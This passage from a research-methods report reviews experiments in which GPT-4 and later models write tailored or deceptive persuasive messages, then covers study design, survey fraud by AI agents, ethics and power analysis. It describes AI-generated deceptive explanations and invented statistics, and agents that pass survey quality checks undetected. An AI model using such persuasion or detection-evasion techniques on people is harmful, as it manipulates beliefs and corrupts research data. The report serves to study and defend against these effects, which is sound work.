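Other researchers have measured attitudes but tailored messages mostly to demographics and politics. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words for 8,587 Americans. GPT-4 could use up to nine details about the reader, such as age, education, occupation and party. Participants read a message tailored to their own details, one tailored to the wrong details, an untailored message or, in the control group, nothing. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message added to support, compared with the control group.

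| Issue | Untailored | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to wrong details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

As in the invented example, correctly tailored messages were more persuasive on average than wrongly tailored ones, but untailored messages were more persuasive than both. Chance could explain these average differences, though on NATO and China the untailored message was significantly better than the correctly tailored one. Using nine details to tailor a message worked no better than using one, and the effect of tailoring didn't differ significantly by education. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may misrepresent what particular groups believe, or reduce them to stereotypes that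 readers find off-putting.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found more support for tailoring. They had 900 Americans debate a person or GPT-4 on an assigned topic, and measured their agreement with the proposition before and after. Some opponents knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Compared with a human opponent who had no such details, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% with the details and by 22% without them, though the 22% increase could be due to chance. Together, these figures imply that the details raised GPT-4's odds by about 49% (p = .04).

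GPT-4 without participants' personal details may have been a weak comparison. The researchers limited it to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and participants who faced it tended to harden their position. Tailoring can help more when the untailored argument is that poor. The experiment also can't show whether the accuracy of the details mattered, because no version of GPT-4 received another person's details. The instruction to use the details "astutely" to persuade might have helped on its own.

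In a third experiment on political issues, Argyle, Busby and colleagues found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one (*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, 2025).

### What counts as a fair test?

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the iPhone adverts, objected to the microtargeting result in a letter. According to Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Teeny and Matz argued that GPT-4 had not personalised the messages enough, and that they would expect a null result from using "simple sociodemographics" instead of "rich psychological characteristics".

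Hackenburg and Margetts accept the first objection, and it is valid. Readers of correctly tailored messages were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of untailored ones to say that the message would persuade someone somewhat similar to them. An experiment with such weak tailoring can't rule out a benefit from stronger tailoring. However, the prompts for the iPhone adverts were just as simple.

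The second objection is only partly right. An experiment that matched messages to age and party can't show that matching them to personality fails. But the debate experiment found a benefit from demographic details, so they are not always useless. Hackenburg and Margetts reply that such characteristics strongly shape political attitudes and how people receive messages, and that campaigns can obtain them. Their point about campaigns is sound, but the one about attitudes is weaker because groups can start from different opinions and still respond to the same arguments, as Coppock found.

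Hackenburg and Margetts's case is strongest on the choice of outcome measure. They compared people's attitudes with those of a control group, while the personality studies measured how persuasive people found an advert or what they said they would pay. Simchon and colleagues defend the use of ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which ratings correlated at .41 with attitudes or intentions. That correlation leaves 83% of the variation unexplained, so it can't show that a small gain in ratings produces any change in belief.

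### Matching in conversation

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, measured both outcomes. They had 1,000 British adults discuss a topic, such as taxing the rich, with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. They randomly assigned the AI an extraverted or introverted manner and a position for or against. This tests whether people respond better to an AI that resembles them, which is slightly different from testing arguments written to suit them.

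Matching the AI's extraversion to the participant's had no detectable effect on either outcome. The extraverted and introverted versions moved opinions by almost the same amount on average (0.198 and 0.200 points). Introverts trusted the introverted AI less than extraverts did.

People rated the AI as more persuasive when it agreed with them, but their opinions moved further towards its side when it disagreed. Some of that movement may have happened without the AI, since extreme answers tend to become milder when people are asked again, and there was no control group. The signs of the reported confidence intervals also don't match the estimates. Even so, ratings of persuasiveness were a poor guide to belief change here.

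In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) separated the effect of adapting an AI's style from that of adapting its arguments. They asked 240 American investors to rank three stocks, discuss them with GPT-5.4, and rank them again. The AI always argued for a ranking chosen in advance. For half the participants, it adapted its tone, punctuation and reply length to their Big Five scores. For an independently chosen half, it tied its arguments to their values and circumstances, such as age, job and income.

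Matching the AI's manner to the reader's personality did not move people's rankings closer to the AI's. Rankings moved by an average of 1.22 with matching and 1.25 without, out of a possible 4. Tailoring the arguments raised the average movement from 0.98 to 1.48 and the share of people who changed their ranking from 35% to 59%. Yet people's ratings of how likely they were to invest in each stock moved equally towards the AI's view with and without tailoring.

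The benefit may depend on whether the personal details are relevant to the decision. Age and income are good reasons to prefer one investment to another, but a person's hobbies had no bearing on the risk in Yazan and colleagues' flood-barrier experiment, where tailored explanations did not help the assistant persuade people. The AI in the investment experiment also had to mention a fact about the person's life in every reply, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts had told GPT-4 to hide what it knew about the reader.

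### How much does matching add?

The microtargeting experiment gives the clearest comparison with a good untailored text. The untailored messages raised support by 6.20 points, and tailoring changed that by −1.37 points. The published p-value of .226 implies a standard error of about 1.13, so the 95% interval is:

−1.37 ± 1.96 × 1.13 = −3.6 to 0.8

For messages like these, tailoring probably adds less than one point to an effect of about six points. The same calculation for the debates gives an increase in odds of between 2% and 117%, so the benefit there could be almost zero or very large.

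There is no comparable estimate for personality, because none of these experiments compared beliefs after a matched text, a good untailored text and no text. Matching adverts to openness or extraversion makes people rate them somewhat more highly, but the two conversation experiments found no reliable effect of personality matching on opinions or rankings. Matching therefore probably adds little to the belief change that a good untailored text produces, though there is no direct estimate for neuroticism. Better models might tailor more skilfully, but they also write better untailored text. Rahman and colleagues note that larger studies of conversations found personalisation mattered less than how developers trained and prompted the model.

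## How should such an experiment be designed?

Many of the weaknesses in the experiments so far come from design choices, such as leaving out a control group, relying on a single text or putting the questionnaire last. Researchers can rarely correct for these choices statistically afterwards.

### State the hypothesis and its direction

A testable hypothesis names the trait, the measure, the outcome and the direction. For example, it could state that the article raises belief less among people who score higher on the verbal CRT. "Cognitive reflection moderates persuasion" is too vague to test, because almost any result would fit it.

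There are plausible reasons to expect reflective people to be either harder or easier to persuade, so a researcher who has already seen the data can pick the explanation that fits. To prevent this, researchers can preregister the study by putting their hypotheses, including the predicted direction of each effect, and their planned analysis in a dated public file before collecting data.

The file should also limit the number of hypotheses. Three traits, two outcomes and two kinds of text give twelve interactions. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant by luck alone is 46%. According to *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects*, many reported differences in treatment effects have turned out to be false, impossible to replicate or overestimated. It recommends looking for such differences only when there is a reason to expect them.

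For neuroticism, the predicted direction of the effect should depend on whether the text contains a warning or reassurance. For education, the evidence shows no clear direction, so calling the analysis exploratory is more honest than inventing a prediction.

### Choose the comparison

Goldstein and colleagues compared GPT-3's propaganda articles both with no article and with the original human-written propaganda. The two comparisons answer different questions.

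Comparing an AI text with no text measures the whole effect of giving someone the text, including side effects of reading anything at all, such as boredom. Suppose that after 800 words, careless readers start leaving their answers near the middle of the scale. This would look like belief change, and if careless readers also have low CRT scores, it would look as if cognitive reflection moderated persuasion. A neutral text of the same length on another topic is usually the best comparison for finding out who is persuadable, because the control group then does the same amount of reading.

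Comparing AI text with human-written text shows whether it matters who wrote it, but the result depends on which human writers the researchers choose. In their survey, Noels and colleagues describe one study that compared GPT-3's vaccination messages with official ones from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and another that compared GPT-4's political messages with those of professional consultants. Unpaid volunteers given ten minutes to write would be easier to beat. The human writers should get the same brief, word limit and rules about truth as the AI. In another study in the survey, an AI told to make up plausible statistics changed people's positions more than ordinary human arguments did, but that comparison can't separate the effect of good writing from the effect of false statistics.

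Noels and colleagues cite evidence that telling readers a text is AI-generated can make it less persuasive. Labeling only the AI texts would therefore mix the effect of the label with that of the writing.

Whether a trait appears to be a moderator can also depend on the comparison text. Suppose an AI text moves low scorers on a trait by 8 points and high scorers by 3, and a human text moves them by 9 and 4. The interaction between trait and text is −5 points when the AI text is compared with a neutral text that moves nobody, but zero when it is compared with the human text, because the AI text is one point weaker in both groups. In this example, the trait predicts how much the AI text persuades a reader, but not the difference in persuasiveness between the AI and human texts.

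### Use many texts and topics

One article can't represent AI writing, however many people read it. Suppose the effects of different AI articles vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. If researchers pick k articles at random, the typical error that comes from the choice of articles is:

4 / √k

This is 4 points with one article and 1 point with 16, and recruiting more readers doesn't reduce it. Interactions can also vary between articles.

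The texts should cover many claims, with several texts for each. With only one text per claim, a weak result could come from an implausible claim or from a poor argument for it. Using more than one model also helps, because a single model may write in ways that others don't.

Researchers must also decide which outputs to keep. Danry and colleagues had GPT-3 write five honest and five deceptive explanations for each of 40 headlines. They ranked the explanations automatically for relevance and lack of repetition, then checked the best ones for truth and logic. After further exclusions, they had 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. This is a sensible way to imitate a propagandist who picks the best output. A study of what people ordinarily get from a chatbot should instead use the first output or a random one. In either case, researchers should publish the prompts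 and the exact model version, since companies change and withdraw their models.

### Measure belief before, after and later

The main outcome should be belief in the claim, measured on a scale with enough points to show small shifts. Measuring belief both before and after participants read the text makes the estimate of the text's effect more precise, but researchers have worried that participants will stick to their first answer to seem consistent, or guess what the study is about.

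Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated six political science experiments in three samples totaling 13,163 American adults and randomly varied whether people gave a rating before the treatment. Treatment effects were slightly but consistently smaller when they did. An earlier study by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston had found no such reduction. Jordan and colleagues still recommend the first rating in most cases, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the small bias. The design also worked when the two ratings were close together, so even a very short survey can use it.

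In a study of moderators, the text will also seem to persuade reflective people less if they are better than others at remembering their first rating, or keener to repeat it. This can happen even when the average bias is small. Researchers can make the first rating harder to remember by collecting it in an earlier session, among questions about other claims.

A delayed follow-up shows whether the change lasts. Noels and colleagues describe experiments in three countries in which the effects of political conversations with AI partly persisted for more than a month. A trait might predict how quickly an effect fades even if it doesn't predict the initial shift, for example because some people look up the claim afterwards.

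### Measure traits before the treatment

Several of the experiments on AI persuasion measured traits last, which can distort their results. Suppose half the participants are calm and half are anxious. Among those who don't read an article about a hidden danger, belief in its claim averages 40 for the calm and 60 for the anxious. Reading the article raises belief by 8 points in both groups, so neuroticism doesn't moderate its effect. But the article also unsettles 40% of the calm readers enough that they score as anxious on a questionnaire afterwards.

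| | People who score as calm | People who score as anxious |
|---|---|---|
| Without the article | 40 | 60 |
| With the article | 48 | 62.3 |
| Apparent treatment effect | 8 | 2.3 |

Of every 100 readers, 70 now score as anxious. Of these, 50 were anxious all along and have an average belief of 68, while 20 were calm and have an average of 48. Together they average 62.3. The researchers would conclude that the article hardly persuades anxious people, although it persuaded them as much as anyone else.

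This is post-treatment bias. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres deliberately produced it in an experiment with 1,234 people on Mechanical Turk (*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, 2018). Participants read a short biography of Allison Eid, a Colorado Supreme Court judge. For a randomly chosen group, the biography added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible US Supreme Court nominee. This lowered support for keeping her in her post by 0.21 points on a four-point scale.

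The researchers then split participants by how close their own politics were to Eid's, based on how participants rated her politics after reading the biography. The endorsement seemed to raise support by 0.26 points among people close to her and lower it by 0.46 among the rest. Both results were highly significant but biased, because the endorsement made Eid look more conservative. The people who felt close to her after reading about it were therefore more conservative than those who felt close to her without it, so the split undid the random assignment.

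Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 of 75 experimental articles in three leading political science journals used post-treatment variables in ways that risked this bias. Checking that average trait scores are the same in both groups doesn't solve the problem, because a study may be too small to detect a difference, and a text can raise some people's scores while lowering others'.

A text can easily affect how anxious people say they are. It is less likely to change their ability to solve CRT problems, and it can't change their highest qualification.

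However, asking these questions before participants read the text may change how they respond to it. Trick questions might make them suspicious of whatever they read next, and questions about how much they worry might make a warning feel more personal. Christiani, Kelly and Morgan (2026) point out in *Measuring racial attitudes pre-treatment in survey experiments* that asking first could also hide an effect. If the questions bring racial attitudes to mind for everyone, including the control group, a treatment that works by doing the same will have a smaller additional effect.

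Albertson and Jessee (2022), in *Moderator Placement in Survey Experiments*, tested whether the placement of moderator questions changes an experiment's result, in a case where it seemed likely to. They asked 1,590 people whether the United States spends too much on "welfare" or on "assistance to the poor", a change of wording known to affect answers. Participants were randomly assigned to answer questions about racial resentment before or after this one. The wording effect was 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1, and it was 0.04 smaller when the resentment questions came afterwards (p = .59). But that p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.19 to 0.11 for the difference, so the order could still have mattered a good deal.

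Sheagley and Clifford (2025), in *No Evidence that Measuring Moderators Alters Treatment Effects*, compared asking about moderators just before the treatment with asking in an earlier session. The treatment effects and interactions were similar across several experiments, except for racial resentment. *Where to place sensitive questions* reports five experiments on measures of prejudice. The placement of these measures sometimes affected the results, but rarely enough to change a study's conclusion. The paper generally recommends asking before the treatment.

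Much of this evidence concerns racial attitudes, so it can't show that asking ten trick questions just before a misleading article is harmless. The CRT and neuroticism questions are safest in an earlier session, which gives any suspicion or worry time to fade, although Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) note in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* that some such effects have lasted for weeks. Researchers who can run only one session could ask the trait questions first and separate them from the text with unrelated questions. They could also randomly assign some participants to answer the trait questions last, to check whether the order matters.

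Some people won't come back for a second session. If researchers assign the texts only when people return, these dropouts make the sample less varied but can't unbalance the groups. Losing people between the reading and the delayed follow-up can, however, because the text may have influenced who left. Researchers should therefore report how many people each group lost.

### Check that attentive people gave the answers

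Montgomery and colleagues apply the same rule to attention checks, such as a question that tells people to choose a particular answer. The checks should come before random assignment, because a long or upsetting text can affect who passes. Researchers designed these checks to catch careless people, but *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* warns that language models can reliably follow such instructions.

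*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that completed surveys on its own and gave coherent answers. The agent passed various quality checks, including logic puzzles, 99.8% of the time. The study showed that an agent could take surveys undetected, but it did not measure how many were doing so.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, estimated how common AI agents are among online survey respondents. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that caught agents without failing many humans. These measured typing patterns, hid instructions in text that only a machine would read, asked for knowledge that few people have, and used Google's reCAPTCHA. Only 2.4% of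 the 211 people failed any of the five.

On seven online platforms, the share of participants who failed the detection tests ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on Mechanical Turk, where the researchers recruited through CloudResearch. These rates are rough because each sample had only 76 to 205 people. Some failures may have come from humans who pasted in text. An agent whose designer knew all the tests escaped detection, but running it cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1.

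In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstated the danger, because an agent on a well-managed platform would also need a credible account history and would have to evade checks for patterns across many surveys. One of the team works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the low failure rate that Zhang and colleagues found on Prolific supports their argument for that platform. The argument doesn't help researchers who use platforms with much higher failure rates.

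Participants can cheat on the CRT even on a good platform, by doing the rest of the survey honestly and asking a chatbot only for the puzzles. The chatbot will answer them all correctly, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their tests may miss this kind of help. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Not all of them were necessarily using AI, but the figure is far above the 6% who failed Zhang and colleagues' tests on the same platform.

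Different kinds of bad data distort moderation in different ways:

- People who ask a chatbot for CRT answers usually make a real interaction look smaller. Suppose a text moves low scorers by 8 points and high scorers by 3, and the groups are the same size. If a fifth of the low scorers get perfect scores with a chatbot, they make up a sixth of the apparent high scorers. The apparent effect in that group rises to 3.8 points, and the interaction shrinks from −5 to −4.2.
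- AI agents can create an interaction that doesn't exist. If a text moves every human by 5 points, and agents that never change their answers make up a sixth of the high scorers, the effect in that group falls to 4.2 points. Reflection would seem to protect people.
- People who can't read the text may have the opposite effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes paid survey takers abroad who know little English and whose answers look like those of bots. They would probably score low on the CRT and not be persuaded by an article they couldn't understand, so reflective people would look easier to persuade.

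According to Rilla and colleagues, asking people not to use AI and blocking copy and paste both reduce AI use somewhat. Neither measure can stop someone from photographing a puzzle with a phone. A strict time limit would make cheating harder, but it would also penalise people for stopping to check their answers, a tendency the CRT is meant to measure. Researchers can remove one motive for cheating by making clear that pay doesn't depend on the score. They can also have a random part of the sample take the test on a supervised video call, and treat the unsupervised participants' scores as suspect if they are much higher.

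### Treat participants properly

A persuasion experiment may leave people believing something false, and researchers who study moderators are looking for the people most likely to be misled. The researchers can't reveal in the consent form which texts are misleading, but they can say that some may be and that participants will find out which at the end. The warning may make participants more sceptical, but equally so in every group.

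Danry and colleagues' study shows how a debriefing can fall short. Participants learned at the start that the questions would be about their attitudes towards information and AI systems, and at the end that some of the AI's feedback had been "simply deceptive". The published wording doesn't identify which feedback, so someone who had come to believe a false headline still had no reason to doubt that headline in particular. A better debriefing lists every false claim the person saw, with a correction and a link to a source. Participants can then rate the claims again, which shows whether the correction worked and whether it worked less well for some people. The control group also needs the corrections if its questions included the false claims.

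Debriefing conflicts with the delayed follow-up. If researchers correct a false claim straight away, the follow-up measures the effect of the correction as well as that of the text. If they wait a month, participants may act on the claim or repeat it to others in the meantime. The simplest solution is to correct false claims straight away and follow up only the true ones. Learning that some articles were false may make people doubt the others, so this design could underestimate how long persuasion lasts.

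Publishing the results needs care too, because a profile of the most persuadable people also helps anyone who wants to target them. Researchers can report interactions with their uncertainty without releasing a tool that ranks individuals by how easy they are to persuade. Detailed personality scores alongside age, job and region could identify someone, so public files should group these details into broad categories. But withholding material makes findings harder to check. Rothschild and colleagues complain that nobody can verify Westwood's main claims because he withheld his code. Giving other researchers the full data under an agreement is a reasonable compromise.

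### A plan for an invented study

Suppose a team wants to know whether AI-written articles about everyday risks, such as spoiled food or worn-out phone batteries, persuade some people more than others. The team could use the following plan, which doesn't cover how many participants to recruit or where.

| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| Hypotheses | People with higher CRT scores change their beliefs less. People higher in neuroticism move further after warnings and less far after reassurance. The analysis of education is exploratory. The team preregisters all of this, along with the smallest difference that would matter. |
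| Comparison | Each person rates six claims. At random, two come with an AI article, two with a human article and two with an article on an unrelated topic. All are about 300 words long and none names its author. The main comparison is between AI articles and unrelated ones. |
| Texts | There are 24 claims. Half warn of a risk and half play one down, and half of each kind are false. Two AI models each write two articles per claim from a fixed prompt, and the team keeps the first outputs of the right length. Paid writers produce two more per claim from the same brief. |
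| Outcome | Participants rate belief from 0 to 100 in the first session, straight after reading and, for true claims only, three weeks later. |
| Traits | In the first session, a week before the articles, participants take the ten-item verbal CRT, a maths test, a short test of general intelligence and eight neuroticism items, and give their highest qualification. |
| Data quality | Both sessions begin with attention checks and tests for AI agents. The team excludes people only before assigning the articles. A random 150 people take the CRT on a supervised video call. |
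| Ethics | The consent form warns that some articles are misleading. False claims concern only minor matters, such as what wears out a phone battery. At the end of the second session, participants see a correction for every false claim they rated, then rate it again. Public data give trait scores in broad bands. |

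## How many participants are needed, and how should the data be analysed?

Researchers often recruit enough people to detect the average effect of a text and then look for moderators in the same data. That sample is far too small to detect most plausible moderators.

### Why interactions need large samples

A study's power is the chance that it finds a significant result when the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a 5% significance test, which requires a true effect 2.80 times as large as its standard error. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and 80% of estimates land no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value. Adding the two distances gives 2.80.

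Suppose N people take part, half of them read the text, and belief has a standard deviation of 1 in each half. The average of N/2 people has a variance of 2/N. Subtracting one average from the other adds their variances, giving 4/N, so the standard error is 2/√N. For an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations:

0.2 = 2.80 × 2/√N

√N = 28

N = 784

Now suppose half the participants score high on a trait and half score low, and the treatment effect is 0.25 in one group and 0.15 in the other. The interaction is the difference between these effects, 0.1. To estimate it, researchers need four averages, each from N/4 people and each with a variance of 4/N. The four variances add up to 16/N, so the standard error is 4/√N:

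0.1 = 2.80 × 4/√N

√N = 112

N = 12,544

With two equal groups, detecting an interaction half the size of the average effect takes 16 times as many people as detecting the average effect itself. The variance of the interaction estimate is four times as large, and halving the size of an effect multiplies the required sample by another four. For example, suppose a text moves belief on a 0–100 scale by 6.25 points in one group and 3.75 in the other. The average effect is 5 points and the interaction is 2.5, or 0.2 and 0.1 standard deviations if belief has a standard deviation of 25 points.

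Andrew Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) made this rule well known. The rule assumes that the interaction is half the size of the average effect, which Gelman calls a useful starting point. In a 2023 follow-up, he works through other cases, which the table applies to an average effect of 0.2.

| Effect in one group | Effect in the other | Difference | People needed |
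|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 12,544 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 3,136 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 784 |

*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* sorts interactions into 12 types because the expected size of an interaction depends on its pattern. For the traits studied in this field, assuming an interaction half the size of the average effect may well be optimistic. In Danry and colleagues' data, the estimated gap between people one standard deviation above and below the average CRT score was under a third of the effect of a deceptive label.

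The comparison is different when a new study tests whether an effect already found in one group, such as students, is weaker in another. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calculates that if the effect is 70% smaller in the new group, the new study needs four times as many people per cell as the original. It also has four cells instead of two, so if the original study had 100 people, the new one needs 800.

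A study with only 784 people has about 10% power to detect the 0.1 difference, because the true difference is only 0.7 standard errors and significance requires an estimate of at least 1.96. In Gelman's simulation, the estimates that reached significance averaged 2.4 standard errors, more than three times the true value. A small study that finds a moderator will therefore usually overestimate its effect.

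### Continuous traits and unreliable tests

Most of the traits here are scores, so researchers can estimate how the treatment effect changes along the whole range. Measure the trait in standard deviations. Within each half of the sample, the slope of belief on the trait has a variance of about 2/N. The interaction d is the difference between those two slopes, so its variance is 4/N and its standard error is 2/√N:

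d = 2.80 × 2/√N

N = (5.60/d)² ≈ 31.4/d²

If the treatment effect changes by 0.05 for each standard deviation of the trait, the study needs about 12,500 participants. This matches the earlier answer because the effect then differs by 0.1 between people one standard deviation above the average and people one standard deviation below it.

An unreliable test shrinks the estimated slope by the square root of its reliability, and N depends on the square of the slope, so the required sample becomes:

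N ≈ 31.4/(d² × reliability)

Detecting a true slope of 0.05 requires about 20,900 people if the reliability is 0.6. The next table uses reliabilities from earlier in the report. The neuroticism reliability assumes the two items correlate at .40.

| Measure | Reliability | People needed for a true slope of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect test | 1 | 12,500 |
| Ten-item verbal CRT | .80 | 15,700 |
| Original three-item CRT | .62 | 20,200 |
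| Two neuroticism items | .57 | 22,000 |
| CRT-2 | .51 | 24,600 |

A few more minutes of testing per person could make the measures more reliable and reduce the number of participants needed by thousands. *Tutorial: Power Analyses for Interaction Effects in Cross-Sectional Regressions* introduces free software that accounts for reliability and requires little or no programming.

### Repeated people and texts

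Few teams can recruit 12,500 people, but collecting ratings both before and after participants read the text reduces the number needed. If the two ratings correlate at .8, adjusting for the first removes 64% of the variance in the second, and the sample needed to detect a slope of 0.05 falls to about 4,500.

Giving each person several texts reduces it further. In the invented plan, everyone rates two claims after reading AI articles and two after reading unrelated ones. Suppose each rating has a variance of 0.36 left after adjusting for the first rating. The difference between a person's two averages then has a variance of 0.36/2 + 0.36/2 = 0.36. People also vary in how persuadable they are for reasons unrelated to the trait, which might add 0.04. With a perfect test, the required number is:

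N = 2.80² × 0.40/0.05² ≈ 1,250

With the verbal CRT's reliability of .80, it is about 1,570.

That figure assumes that reflection matters equally for every claim. If the slope instead varies between claims with a standard deviation of 0.05, the choice of 24 claims adds 0.05²/24, or 0.000104, to the variance of the estimated slope. For 80% power the total variance can't exceed (0.05/2.80)², or 0.000319, which leaves 0.000215 for differences between people. The required sample rises to about 1,860 with a perfect test and 2,330 with the verbal CRT. With seven claims or fewer, the variance from the claims alone would exceed the limit, so no number of participants would be enough.

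The analysis has to allow for these repetitions. Suppose 500 people each rate 20 headlines, with each person seeing only one kind of feedback, and two ratings from the same person correlate at .3. The variance of a person's average is larger than it would be for 20 independent ratings by a factor of:

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3 = 6.7

The 10,000 ratings are therefore worth only about 1,500 independent ones. An analysis that ignores this will often find moderators that don't exist.

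The usual remedy is a multilevel model, which estimates how much answers vary between people, between texts and from one rating to the next. If each person sees both AI and unrelated articles, the model should also let the treatment effect differ between people. It should let both the treatment effect and the interaction differ between claims. Leaving out the terms that vary by claim means assuming that the 24 claims are the only ones of interest.

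### Splits, subgroups and extra tests

Researchers often divide participants at the median and compare high scorers with low scorers, which treats someone just above the median the same as the top scorer. For a trait that follows a bell curve, the two-group version correlates at about .80 with the original score and keeps 64% of its information. A study that needed 12,500 people to detect a slope with the original scores would need about 19,700 after the split.

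*The median split* (2015) defends splitting participants at the median as acceptable when the predictors are uncorrelated. *Median splits, Type II errors, and false–positive consumer psychology* (2015) disputes the arguments for it and reports technical errors in the simulations behind them. Random assignment makes the text and the trait uncorrelated, so the simplest experiment meets the first paper's condition, but the split still reduces power. The condition fails once researchers add a second trait that is correlated with the first. Scores on a three-item CRT also can't be divided evenly. In Frederick's sample, the closest split would have put about 60% of people in the low group. Researchers who want two groups for a graph can still use the full score in the model.

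Another common mistake is to test the text's effect separately in each group and claim moderation because only one result is significant. Suppose the effect is 5 points among low scorers and 3 among high scorers, each with a standard error of 2. The first is significant (p = .01) and the second is not (p = .13). But the difference between the two effects is 2 points, with a standard error of √(2² + 2²) = 2.83, which is not significant (p = .48).

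This mistake is easy to make with an ordinary sample. Suppose the true effect is 0.2 in both halves of the 784-person experiment. Each half has 392 people, which gives about 51% power, so about 50% of such studies would find a significant effect in exactly one half and appear to show a moderator when there is none. Data Colada lists this error among the likely reasons that so many small studies seem to find interactions. Testing d itself avoids the error.

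Testing many traits also raises the risk of false positives, as Rohrer and Arslan (2021) point out in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*. Gelman warns that researchers can use an interaction to claim a finding after their main prediction has failed. One of his examples is a claim that men's arm size affects their political attitudes, which relied on an interaction with their parents' socioeconomic status.

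The available corrections differ in strictness. Suppose a team tests five traits and gets p-values of .004, .012, .028, .20 and .60.

- The Bonferroni correction divides .05 by the number of tests. Only .004 is below .01, so one result survives.
- Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with .05/5, the next with .05/4 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The first two survive, because .012 is below .0125 but .028 is above .0167. Like Bonferroni, it keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni.
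- The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the results it accepts. It compares the p-values with .01, .02, .03, .04 and .05, finds the largest one that passes, and accepts it along with all the smaller ones. Here three survive.

Holm's method suits a short list of preregistered hypotheses, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits an exploratory search for traits to test in another study. Correcting for ten tests with a threshold of .005 raises the number of participants needed to detect a slope of 0.05 from 12,500 to about 21,300.

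Adjusting for other traits is another place where analyses go wrong. To find out whether reflection moderates persuasion independently of maths ability, many researchers would simply add the maths score to the model. That removes the link between maths and belief, but not the possibility that maths ability changes the treatment effect. As Data Colada argues, when the effect of interest is an interaction, the controls should be interactions too. With G for the maths score, the model becomes:

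Y = a + bT + cM + dTM + eG + fTG

The extra term requires a larger sample when the traits overlap. Meyer and colleagues' CRT and maths scores correlated at .75, so they share 56% of their variation. Separating their interactions multiplies the required sample by 1/(1 − .75²), or about 2.3. Even with that larger sample, d describes who is persuaded but doesn't explain why. Liu, Liu and Xu (2025) caution against causal language about a moderator that nobody randomised in *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects*.

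### When the effect doesn't follow a straight line

The model with the dTM term assumes that each extra point on the trait changes the treatment effect by the same amount. Suppose people with low CRT scores can't follow an article's argument, people with middling scores follow it but miss its gaps, and people with high scores notice the gaps. The article might move the three groups by 3, 8 and 3 points. The best straight line through these effects is flat, so the model would show no moderation.

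Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu (2018), in *How Much Should We Trust Estimates from Multiplicative Interaction Models*, checked the assumption that an effect changes at a constant rate as the moderator increases. They examined 46 interactions from 22 articles in leading political science journals, and the assumption held in only about 48% of cases. Without it, in roughly 70% of cases they could no longer show that the effect differed between typical low and typical high values of the moderator.

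They suggest dividing participants into three equal groups by their score on the moderator, estimating the effect at the middle of each group, and checking whether the three estimates lie near the straight line. Unlike a median split, this method uses the differences between scores within each group. Their other method, a kernel estimator, estimates the effect at every level of the trait, giving most weight to participants whose scores are close to that level. According to Liu and colleagues, the kernel estimator is usually sufficient for experiments.

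When readers look along a curve for places where the effect differs from zero, they are in effect running many tests at once. An ordinary 95% interval is designed for only one point on the curve. Liu and colleagues recommend uniform intervals, which are wider and have a 95% chance of containing the whole curve.

No method of analysis can make up for a lack of people at one end of the scale. In Frederick's sample, 17% scored 3 out of 3. At that rate, a persuasion experiment with 600 participants would have only about 100 people in the top group, and the treatment effect among them would have a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations, as large as the average effect in the earlier examples. Hainmueller and colleagues advise plotting how many people in each condition have each score, so that readers can see where an estimate relies on the model rather than on data.

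Simonsohn (2025), in *Dear Political Scientists*, objects that the three-group method can produce false interactions in observational data. In his example, professors rate applicants only on test scores, and each extra point counts for less at higher scores. Applicants with more research experience tend to have higher scores, so the method makes it look as if the professors gave test scores less weight for applicants with more experience. Hainmueller and colleagues reply that they are estimating a different quantity, in which test scores may vary along with experience.

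Random assignment avoids this problem, because whether someone reads the text is unrelated to their traits. But the problem can return if researchers study something participants choose, such as how long they talk to a chatbot. People high in need for cognition, who enjoy thinking, may talk for longer. If each extra minute persuades less than the one before, need for cognition will seem to make people harder to persuade even if it makes no difference. *Interacting With Curves* reports that in realistic cases of this kind, a standard analysis can find a false interaction every time. Simonsohn's alternative is a generalised additive model, which estimates the shape of each relationship instead of assuming it (Data Colada).

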